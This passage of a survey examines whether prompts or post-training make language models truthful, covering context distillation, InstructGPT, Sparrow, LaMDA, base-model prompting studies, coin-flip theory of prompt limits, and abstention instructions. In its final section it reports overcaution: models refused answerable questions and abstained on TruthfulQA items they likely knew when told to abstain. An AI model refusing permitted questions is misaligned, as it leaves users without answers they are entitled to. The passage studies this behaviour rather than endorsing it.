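Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, and p₀ is the original model, which reads the prompt before the text. The model in training, p_θ, has weights θ and sees only the text. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

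D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. The researchers put the prompt in front of a mix of general training text and text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model over this text and stored its 50 most likely next tokens at every position, along with their probabilities. They then trained models of every size to match those probabilities without the prompt.

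Context distillation differs from ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt, as Askell and colleagues illustrate with counting. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt will almost certainly continue with 64. If the researchers instead fine-tune the model on that list, it learns that text like "1, 2, 3" is common. It then predicts the next number with high probability once a sequence is under way, but it is unlikely to begin a new text with 64. Context distillation aims to make the model behave as if the list were already in its prompt, so if it succeeded completely, the model would start at 64 with an empty prompt.

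Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many, but not all, of Anthropic's tests. Contractors chose the prompted models over the distilled ones about 54% of the time.

Distillation also copies the prompt's mistakes, which follows from the loss. Suppose that the prompted model answers some question wrongly 70% of the time and correctly 30% of the time. A distilled model with the same probabilities has a loss of zero. Now suppose that a model in training has somehow got better, and is wrong only 10% of the time. Its loss on this question, using natural logarithms, is

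0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.9) ≈ 1.03

so training pushes it back towards the wrong answer. Nothing in the loss refers to the truth. If a developer distilled the expert prompt into the invented model from earlier, the new model would answer 82% of questions correctly without any prompt, and would still get only 5% right where the fact was missing. (A small model that learns from a larger one can pick up some of the larger one's knowledge, but that comes from the larger model's training and not from the prompt.)

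Changing the weights is therefore not enough to make a model more truthful than its prompted version. Similarly, raters liked Gopher fine-tuned on real dialogue no better than Gopher with the prompt alone. The training has to use some signal about which answers are better. In 2022, three research groups published comparisons of prompted models with models trained on such signals.

### GPT-3 with a prompt against InstructGPT

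OpenAI's InstructGPT started from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write model answers and to rank answers that the model had produced. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers and used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. For a request x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the reward model r learns by minimising

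−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. OpenAI then used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning. Unlike the distillation loss, this procedure can lower the probability of a false answer that the original model favours, provided that the contractors notice it is false.

The researchers also tested GPT-3 with a prompt to make the comparison fair. Two of them held a contest in which each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before users' requests. The winning text was the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model.

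Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with the winning prompt 71% of the time (±4 points). The prompt therefore reduced the odds in InstructGPT's favour from about 5.7 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, a large reduction for two hours' work. But even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the full-sized GPT-3 with its prompt. The test requests came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on requests written for GPT-3 and got similar results, but they left the prompted version out of that test.

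The truthfulness figures are less useful here because Ouyang and colleagues report them for GPT-3, not specifically for GPT-3 with the prompt. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the source text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but still fell far short of the human score of 95%. *TruthfulQA* estimates, by extending the trend in a straight line, that an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would reach only 48%.

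Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The examples did not resemble what users asked for, and contractors rated the resulting models about the same as GPT-3 with the winning prompt, which had taken an hour to find.

### Prompted Chinchilla against Sparrow

DeepMind made a similar comparison with two versions of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter successor to Gopher. Dialogue-Prompted Chinchilla had only a prompt. Sparrow had also been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with people judging which replies they preferred and whether a reply broke any of a list of rules. It could also search the web. The table combines results from two 2022 DeepMind sources, the paper *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* and the post *Building safer dialogue agents*.

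| Measure | Prompted Chinchilla | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Factual replies true or mostly true | 63% | 82% |
| Factual replies entirely true | 44% | 63% |
| Users who found the model trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% | 69% |
| Rules broken when people tried to provoke it | roughly 24% | 8% |

For the rows on truth, some of the researchers checked 100 conversations with each model against outside sources. The 24% is an estimate based on DeepMind's statement that the original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often as Sparrow.

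Almost a fifth of Sparrow's factual replies were still not mostly true, and *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* notes that anyone looking for mistakes could find them easily. The comparison also combines two changes, since the prompted version in these conversations had no search tool. DeepMind measured them separately in another test, which asked whether replies with evidence were plausible and supported by that evidence. In that test, the prompted model could also search, and trained reward models picked the best of eight drafts for both models. The prompted model succeeded 71% of the time and Sparrow 78%. The test does not check whether the claims are true, but it suggests that search and the choice among drafts account for a good part of Sparrow's advantage.

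Training did not make Sparrow any better than the prompted model at resisting attempts to draw out stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice. DeepMind had collected less data on the rules against these. Reinforcement learning also made Sparrow more likely to favour answers that fitted social stereotypes.

### Untuned and fine-tuned LaMDA

LaMDA was Google's family of dialogue models, with up to 137 billion parameters. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) compared the base models with versions fine-tuned on crowdworkers' ratings. The fine-tuned model learned to score its own candidate replies for safety and quality, and to check claims using outside sources such as a search tool.

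Making the base model larger improved the quality of its replies but did little for safety. Thoppilan and colleagues expected this, because a model trained only to predict text learns from safe and unsafe examples alike. Fine-tuning improved every measure at every size. The largest fine-tuned model gave replies that made sense in context 92.3% of the time, and the researchers estimated that a base model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to do as well. A high score on that measure is little evidence of truthfulness, because a program that replies "I don't know" to questions and "Ok" to anything else can score 70%. When the fine-tuned model made claims about the outside world, known sources supported 73.2% of its replies, far below the result for crowdworkers who could use the same tools.

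In most of these tests, the base model had no written prompt beyond the conversation itself. The most relevant comparison is a separate experiment in which the base and fine-tuned models both received a few turns of dialogue to set up a role, such as teaching or recommending content. Raters judged whether each reply suited the role and whether it was helpful, which required correct information. The few turns of dialogue were enough for both models to take on their roles fairly well, but the fine-tuned model was significantly more helpful.

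### The case for prompting

Two well-known papers reached more favourable conclusions about prompts. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) reported that simple prompts made the model considerably better at handling unfamiliar data, avoiding social bias, matching its confidence to its accuracy, and getting facts right. It used "reliable" to cover all four qualities, which is broader than behaving as wanted nearly every time. To improve factuality, it updated the model's knowledge by putting facts in the prompt, so the added information came from outside the model.

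Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made a more direct challenge in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, arguing that post-training mostly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that its knowledge comes from the base model. To test this, they had a post-trained Llama 2 model answer 1,000 requests, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token of the answers. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The two models disagreed mostly on words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

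They then wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens for base models, containing a set of rules and three carefully styled examples. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows its factuality scores.

| Base model | Plain template | With the prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.50 | 4.29 |

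These are large gains, and in two of the three cases the prompted model scored higher than the post-trained one. Lin and colleagues also found that, in one case, training introduced an error. The prompted Mistral model correctly answered that Facebook had changed its company name to Meta, whereas the post-trained version answered that it had not.

The token study is weaker evidence than it appears, because the base model predicted each token with the post-trained model's earlier tokens as context, and these guided its predictions. If 7.8% of tokens fall outside the base model's top three, a 200-token answer contains about 16 of them. Just one, such as "cannot", can determine whether the reply makes a claim or declines to.

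Lin and colleagues' central claim also fits the view that a prompt can bring out a base model's knowledge but cannot add to it. Their results suggest that post-training that only teaches style has the same limit. They wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need post-training.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, replied in 2024 with *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They tested the same prompt on more models with MT-Bench, a standard set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

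| Base model | First turn, prompted | First turn, post-trained | Second turn, prompted | Second turn, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

In the first turn, prompted base models scored higher than their post-trained versions only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. With newer and stronger models, the prompted versions scored clearly lower, and the gap was much wider in the second turn. Part of the reason is that the prompt's three examples are all single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues rewrote them as two-turn conversations, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the 7.73 of its post-trained version.

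They also tested parts of the prompt separately. Leaving out the written rules, which ask for honesty among other things, made no clear difference to one Mistral model's scores. The examples could raise or lower scores. With six well-chosen examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on the first turn. When the researchers moved each answer to the wrong question, the score fell to 2.13, presumably because the model followed the pattern of irrelevant answers.

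Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same examples either in the prompt or for fine-tuning. With a small number of high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost equally on the first turn of MT-Bench. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn, where the prompted models did even worse than the base model with no examples. MT-Bench grades the overall quality of answers, not their truth, so these results are better evidence about reliability than about factual accuracy. On reliability, they support Lin and colleagues for a single question but contradict them for a follow-up.

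### Prompts on top of post-training

Developers could combine prompting with training. Lin and colleagues mention that Anthropic's 2022 work on training with human feedback used a prompt of fourteen examples together with context distillation. Sparrow also had a prompt as well as its training, and the prompt text reproduced in *DeepMind Sparrow Dialogue model* opens with the same "highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI assistant" as Gopher's. Today's assistants generally use a system prompt with a post-trained model.

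A prompt can do more with a model trained to follow instructions. In one test on TruthfulQA, Ouyang and colleagues told both GPT-3 and InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" when they were not certain of the answer. InstructGPT tended to give a true but uninformative reply instead of a confident falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this. Both models had the same instruction, so the difference came from training.

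## Coin-flip predictors and the limits that can be proved

The comparisons so far tested prompts that somebody happened to write, so a better prompt might always exist. Researchers can't search every possible text or write down exactly what a language model learned in training, but they can come close to doing both with small networks that predict coin flips. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such networks on flips, for which a short formula gives the ideal prediction. They could then measure how close a prompt brings a network to that ideal, and determine when only changing the weights can reach it.

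### The experiment

Genewein and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. Each training sequence was 100 flips of one coin. Before each sequence, the program drew a new bias, the coin's probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each network received the flips but not the bias, and had to give a probability of heads for each next flip.

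For these coins, the ideal predictor is

P(next flip is heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

This is the mixture formula from the first section, with the coin's bias in place of the kind of text. The prediction starts at 1/2 and depends only on the number of heads and tails so far, not on their order.

The researchers then adapted the trained networks to a new target, either by changing their weights or by putting a prefix before the flips. The prefix was a short prompt, six symbols long in the main experiments. For each method, they tuned on sequences of 50 flips, repeated the tuning ten times from different random starting points, and tested the results on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips.

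They measured performance by regret, which compares the network with an oracle that knows the coin's bias:

regret = E[log P(flips | coin) − log π(flips | prefix)]

Here P is the oracle's probability for the whole sequence, π is the network's, and E is the average over many sequences. Regret is zero only if the network predicts as well as the oracle. For example, if a coin has a bias of 0.2 and the network gives 0.5 for the first flip, its regret on that flip is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19.

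### Reaching a single coin

Suppose the target is one coin with a bias of 0.2. After a prefix of three tails, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.2 on the next flip, which is exactly right. But later flips still move the prediction. A head on the next flip raises it to 2/6, or 0.33, and a tail lowers it to 1/6, or 0.17. A prefix of 19 heads and 79 tails also gives 0.2, but one more head raises the prediction only to 21/101, or 0.208.

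This example illustrates a general result in favour of prompting. Genewein and colleagues show that for any single task covered in training, some long enough prefix will bring the ideal predictor as close as desired to the best possible performance. A "task" here is one source of sequences, such as a coin with a fixed bias.

Six coin flips are not enough to reach the optimal prediction, because the nearest predictions a prefix of that length can produce are 1/8 and 2/8. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 possible prefixes on their networks, and none reached the optimum.

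Both networks did better with a soft prefix. A network turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prefix supplies such lists directly, and training adjusts the numbers to reduce prediction errors while the network's weights stay fixed. The numbers need not correspond to any token, so a user couldn't type a soft prefix into a chat window. With six lists of 128 numbers each, both networks predicted the 0.2 coin optimally for the 50 flips used in tuning, and only slightly worse up to 200 flips. Most methods of changing the weights also worked very well.

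### Where prefixes fail

Now suppose that the target is an even mix of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and that one coin is chosen at random for each sequence. The ideal predictor starts at 0.5. After one head, the 0.8 coin is four times as likely as the other, so the right prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads, the odds favor the 0.8 coin by more than a million to one, and the right prediction is 0.80. It can't go higher because neither coin has a higher bias. After the same ten heads, a predictor trained on coins of every bias, with no prefix, gives 11/12, or about 0.92.

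A prefix can correct some of these predictions, but it makes others worse. The table shows the ideal predictions for the two-coin target next to those of the predictor trained on all biases.

| Flips so far | Ideal for the two coins | No prefix | Prefix of 3 tails | Prefix of 3 heads, 3 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
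| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 10 tails | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The balanced prefix in the last column nearly corrects the predictions after ten heads or ten tails by making the predictor slow to move away from 0.5. But this slowness makes the predictions wrong in the more typical case of eight heads and two tails.

The reason lies in how a prefix changes the probabilities of the possible biases. After h heads and t tails, the probability of a bias θ is proportional to

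θ^h × (1 − θ)^t

This curve has a single peak, at h/(h + t), whatever the prefix. Matching the two-coin target would take two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, with nothing between them. A prefix of three heads and three tails puts the peak at 0.5, a bias that neither coin has, and makes 0.5 about 3.8 times as likely as either 0.2 or 0.8. With twenty of each, 0.5 is about 7,500 times as likely. So a longer prefix only concentrates the probability around one bias.

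A prefix can at best match the centre and spread of the target. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) searched for the best prefix of up to 100 flips for several pairs of coins. For biases of 0.4 and 0.6, it was 11 heads and 11 tails, which gives the predictor a standard deviation of exactly 0.1, matching the pair's. For 0.2 and 0.8, using no prefix worked best, because the pair's standard deviation is 0.3, the predictor starts at 0.29, and every prefix reduces it.

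The networks' results matched this argument. No prefix of length six reached the optimum on the two-coin target. Soft prefixes improved on the untuned network but fell short of the optimum, and lengthening them to 25 made little difference. Tuning all the weights reached it. The gap matters more in long sequences. The ideal predictor for the two coins has a total regret of at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however many flips it predicts, whereas the ideal predictor for all biases, with no prefix, has a regret of about 2.15 after 200 flips, and that regret keeps growing.

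The proof covers only ideal predictors with ordinary symbols in the prefix. The failure of soft prefixes is an experimental result, and Genewein and colleagues say the limits of soft prefixes are unclear. Oddly, a soft prefix brought an untrained Transformer close to the optimum on the same two-coin target, although its predictions quickly got worse after the 50 flips used in tuning.

Their other limit concerns substantially new tasks, such as predicting a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. The ideal predictor for ordinary coins only counts heads and tails, so after any even number of alternating flips it still gives 0.5. No prefix can make it depend on the last flip, because nothing in its training rewarded that, but changing the weights could teach it the new rule. A coin with a bias of 0.2137 is not substantially new, even if that exact value never came up in training,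 because the predictor already handles biases on either side of it.

Genewein and colleagues also describe exceptions. If training covered only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves both biases as likely as before. An unusual prompt can even widen the range of likely biases. Suppose 99% of coins are fair and 1% always land tails. Seven tails in a row make the two kinds almost equally likely. A theoretical predictor that covers every computable source of data could be prompted to approximate any of them, but the prompts might have to be extremely long. It is not known whether short prompts would be enough.

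Changing the weights is not always the better choice. Genewein and colleagues note that doing so permanently alters the network and would make it worse at its original task, unless the developer keeps a copy of the old weights. They also cite evidence that language models sometimes generalise better from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same material.

### The best prompt can look unlike the target

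Even when a good prompt exists, it may not look like the behaviour the developer wants. Wenliang and colleagues studied a predictor trained on flips of two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. The best prompt for getting it to predict the 70% coin is all heads, rather than the more obvious choice of a typical sample from that coin, with about 70% heads.

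Bayes' rule explains this. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.7 coin by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Five heads in a row, which a 0.7 coin produces only 17% of the time, raise the odds from even to about 525 to 1, and the prediction for the next flip is 0.699. Three heads and two tails, a much more typical sample, raise them only to 6 to 1, and the prediction is 0.629. A good prompt has to rule out the alternatives that training left open, so anyone who doesn't know those alternatives will find a good prompt hard to write or recognise.

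The best prompt also depends on how much text follows it. Suppose a predictor is trained on coins of all biases, the target probability of heads is 0.7, and the prompt is limited to ten flips. The best prompt for predicting one flip is six heads and two tails, since (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) is exactly 0.7. For predicting ten flips, the best prompt is seven heads and three tails. The predictions then start slightly too low, at 0.67, but later flips shift them less because the prompt is longer.

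In another experiment, the prompt showed eight plays on a slot machine with two levers, each of which paid out with an unknown probability. The networks had trained on the games of simulated players of varying skill. Prompts taken from the most skilled player's games, the intuitive choice for bringing out skilled play on a new machine, worked less well than the best prompts Wenliang and colleagues found by exhaustive search. Those prompts showed little exploration and mostly kept to the lever that was paying out. The skilled player's games had to be about four times as long for the network to earn as much.

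This matters for the prompts for Gopher and Anthropic's assistant, which consisted largely of sample conversations in the desired style. Such samples may be sensible but not the most effective choice. Wenliang and colleagues looked for similar effects in language models, using film reviews and candidate prompts written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best prompt for predicting positive or negative reviews did not always have the same sentiment as the reviews. Testing on 250 reviews, they rarely identified the best prompt, and they needed about 1,700 to find it half the time. A developer who compares prompts on a few dozen conversations is therefore unlikely to pick the best one, although several others may be nearly as good.

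### When the prompt does not identify the task

The coin experiments assume that whoever chooses the prefix knows the target and can search for a way to convey it. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) considers what happens when the prompt conveys too little. It treats prompting as a communication channel. A user has one of K tasks in mind and writes a prompt, the system interprets or rewrites it, and a solver acts on the result. The solver can be arbitrarily capable.

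Their main theorem gives a minimum for the average error, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers the user wants and those the system gives:

error ≥ α × δ × max(0, 1 − (B + log 2) / log K)

α is the probability that the user's task is one of the K tasks, which are all equally likely. B is the most information about the task that can reach the solver. δ measures how different the tasks are. If the solver receives the same input for two of them, its average error on the pair is at least δ. More training data or a larger model cannot reduce the error below this minimum.

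With 1,024 tasks, log K is 10 bits and log 2 is 1 bit. If only 4 bits about the task get through, the factor on the right is 1 − 5/10, so the error is at least half of α × δ. If 9 bits get through, the lower bound on the error is zero, so the theorem sets no limit. Nine bits is very little, since one token from Gopher's vocabulary of 32,000 can carry almost 15. The theorem therefore matters mainly where a user's words are vague or the system discards part of them. One of the examples is a patient who rates pain from 1 to 10. Two patients whose pain differs slightly may both say 7, and no doctor or model can tell them apart by that number alone.

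Mguni and colleagues also prove that an error remains if safety rules forbid the answer the user wants, even when the system understands the request perfectly. They stress that both results show only that for some tasks, no permitted prompt removes the error, not that prompting fails on every task.

A factual question, such as who won the 2021 US Open, is usually clear, but the formula still applies if each possible answer counts as a separate task. The tournament has 128 players, so log K is 7 bits. If the model's training ended before the tournament and all the players seem equally likely to win, a prompt containing only "always tell the truth" carries no information about the winner. B is then zero, and the factor is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. Adding the winner's name to the prompt brings the minimum to zero. Mguni and colleagues don't discuss such a case, and the numbers are only illustrative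 because some players are favourites.

### Coin flips in language models

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary language models on coin problems. The researchers told each model how often a coin landed on heads, then measured the probability it gave to "heads" as the next word. Base models gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, largely regardless of the stated frequency, and larger models did no better. Post-trained models followed the stated frequency more closely, especially when the coin always landed on the same side. All the models tested were small by current standards, with at most about 12 billion parameters.

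Showing the models example flips worked better than describing the coin. Three examples helped considerably, and the predictions then changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that older flips counted for less. In Llama 3.1 8B, each new flip reduced the weight of every earlier flip to about 88% of its previous value, so even an endless run of examples carries the weight of only about eight flips. For the post-trained version, the figure was 47%, equivalent to about two flips. After a long prefix, later flips would barely change an ideal predictor's estimate, but in these models the effect of the prefix fades.

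Newer and larger models also had trouble following probabilities specified in words. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw random numbers from 15 distributions. Ten of the models failed on every distribution when asked for one number in each of 1,000 separate requests. When the models were asked for 1,000 numbers in one response, the median pass rate was 7%. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure, but its own choices of heads and tails do not match it.

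*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports a more favourable result, finding that larger models could generate good samples from a given distribution. In some cases their samples matched it more closely than a true random sampler's would. Real random draws deviate by chance, so this suggests that the models may have been balancing their later answers against their earlier ones. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes similar behaviour, in which a model's second choice seemed to compensate for its first. A model can do this only if its earlier choices are in its context, which would help explain why sampling across separate requests is so much harder.

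These tests show that a task can be possible in theory but hard to achieve with the prompt a person would naturally write. A language model has very likely been trained on text about biased coins, yet stating in plain words that a coin has a bias of 0.7 often fails to produce that bias in the model's output.

### What carries over to conversation

Genewein and colleagues caution that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs may all make a real large language model depart from Bayesian prediction, though they expect the Bayesian account to fit better as models improve. They also admit that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new to a large model, because nobody knows exactly what its training text covered, and the model can carry out complicated procedures that it infers from its prompt. Wenliang and colleagues likewise say that their work on binary sequences does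 not support definite claims about the largest models, and they did not fully study the effects of post-training.

The limit on new tasks carries over best to language models. The alternating coin resembles the missing fact in the invented example, a fact that no mix of careful and careless text made easier to get right. The comparison isn't exact, because a language model may still guess the fact, or copy it from the prompt if the developer includes it there.

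The limit on mixtures is much closer to an analogy. A developer might want an assistant that answers confidently when it knows something and hesitates when it doesn't, but a prompt full of confident answers could push it towards confidence everywhere, as a run of heads pushes a coin predictor towards one bias. However, a conversation contains many questions, and a careful writer is sure about some and unsure about others. If the training text includes enough such writers, their mixed behaviour is itself a single task that a prompt might elicit. Genewein and colleagues prove something similar for a predictor trained on sequences of successively longer segments, each with a newly chosen coin, although they call their constructions somewhat artificial. The proofs therefore do not settle whether a prompt can make an assistant hesitate on the right questions.

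## Instructions to be accurate or to admit ignorance

A developer can prompt a model to hold back when it is unsure. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, asked a language model to write biographies at a stated level of factuality and found that the request made no clear difference. After they fine-tuned the model to respond to the same request, it did better but still missed the target most of the time.

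The model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a post-trained model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a biography of a named person and told the model to output information it was 80%, 90% or 100% confident in. FactScore, an automatic method, split each biography into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. A biography met a target of 0.9 if at least 90% of its facts were correct. The table shows the percentage of biographies that met each target, for 183 people who did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

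| Method | Target 0.8 | Target 0.9 | Target 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Instruction only | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Instruction after fine-tuning | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

With one biography per person, the first two rows differ by only two or three biographies, too few to show that the instruction did any harm. The instruction plainly didn't help, though. Gong and colleagues report that fine-tuning brought relative gains of 17.2% and 130% at the two lower targets, 0.8 and 0.9, over the model given no instruction. Compared with the instruction alone, fine-tuning raises the success rate by about 26% at 0.8 and more than triples it at 0.9.

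To make the training data, Gong and colleagues had Mistral write about 500 other people, and GPT-4 split each text into facts. They asked Mistral whether each fact was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. They then deleted the facts Mistral was least confident in, one at a time, until the rest met a given target. Repeating this for ten targets produced 3,302 training examples. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to leave out doubtful details, and checks from outside the model determined when to stop deleting.

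In the bottom row, at least 23.6% of the biographies written for a target of 1.0 would also pass at 0.9, because a biography with no errors meets both lower targets. Only 12.6% of those written for 0.9 passed, so a user who wants 90% accuracy is more likely to get it by asking this model for 100%. Average factuality rose with the requested level, which suggests that a higher number made the model more cautious, but the model did not reliably meet the level requested. Gong and colleagues write that frontier models do not reliably follow such requests either, but they report results only for Mistral.

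### Expert roles

Telling a model that it is an expert is a less direct way to ask for accuracy. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School tested this in *Prompting Science Report 4*. They gave models difficult academic questions along with a role, such as "a world-class physics expert". Some roles were experts in the question's subject, some were experts in a different subject, and some had little knowledge (a layperson, a young child and a toddler). Notes on the study, *Basil et al 2025*, list six models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

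Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy. Experts in the wrong field sometimes lowered it, and the low-knowledge roles often did. The invented example of careful and careless text would explain this lopsided result. If post-training has already raised the share of careful text to nearly 100%, describing an expert can hardly raise it further, while describing a toddler can still lower it a lot. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people expected personas to help when language models first came out, but "it matters less today".

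### When a guess is worth the risk

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models answer even when they lack the fact. Base models make some errors even if their training text contains none. A person's birthday, for example, can't be inferred from other facts about them, so a model can only learn it from the text, and a single mention is little to learn from. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

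Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way, so developers who tune their models to do well on them are training the models to guess.

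Kalai and colleagues propose a different scoring rule and want tests to state it in every question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% it should abstain, because answering would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which must be a slip. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

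A developer could put the same rule into a system prompt, but whether it would work depends on the model. Suppose a model is given 100 questions. Its answer has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 20% chance on the other 40. The threshold is 0.75, so each error subtracts 3 points.

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 65 | 35 | 0 | −40 |
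| Abstains on 40 questions at random | 39 | 21 | 40 | −24 |
| Abstains on the 40 hard questions | 57 | 3 | 40 | 48 |
| Abstains on everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The model can get from the first row to the third only if its confidence tracks its accuracy, high on the 60 questions and low on the 40, and also governs its output. A model that is 90% confident about everything will answer everything, and so will one whose confidence is accurate but doesn't affect what it writes. Abstaining at random also removes errors, but the remaining answers are still wrong 35% of the time. As the last row shows, a strict enough rule makes a useless model look better than one that answers freely.

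Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can follow such thresholds, but the example that opens their paper is discouraging. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only "if you know". In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong: "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. Shanahan and colleagues would expect answers to vary this much when a model is making them up, so repeated sampling could have exposed the problem that the instruction did not prevent.

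### An instruction to abstain

Instructions worked well in other tests. For *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) wrote 50 items, most of them a question with text to answer it from. Ten were answerable. For the other forty, the right response was to abstain, because the text was missing or irrelevant, two sources contradicted each other, or the prompt demanded a confident answer that nothing supported. A system prompt told the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient.

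| Model | Hallucinations, no instruction | Hallucinations, with instruction | Answerable items refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 0 of 10 |

This short instruction had a large effect. GPT-4o mini went from picking a side on all ten items with conflicting sources to abstaining on all ten. But the test's mix of items favours caution, since a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have had no hallucinations and scored 80% overall. One needless refusal in ten is also too small a sample to estimate how often such refusals would occur in use.

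Hintsanen's larger test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, the collection about common misconceptions. The space for supporting text was left empty, so no question was treated as answerable, and every response other than an abstention counted as a hallucination. None of the models abstained without the instruction. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained 62% of the time. The two stronger models surely knew the answers to many of these questions, so the test measures how well a model obeys an instruction to abstain, not whether it abstains on the questions it would get wrong.

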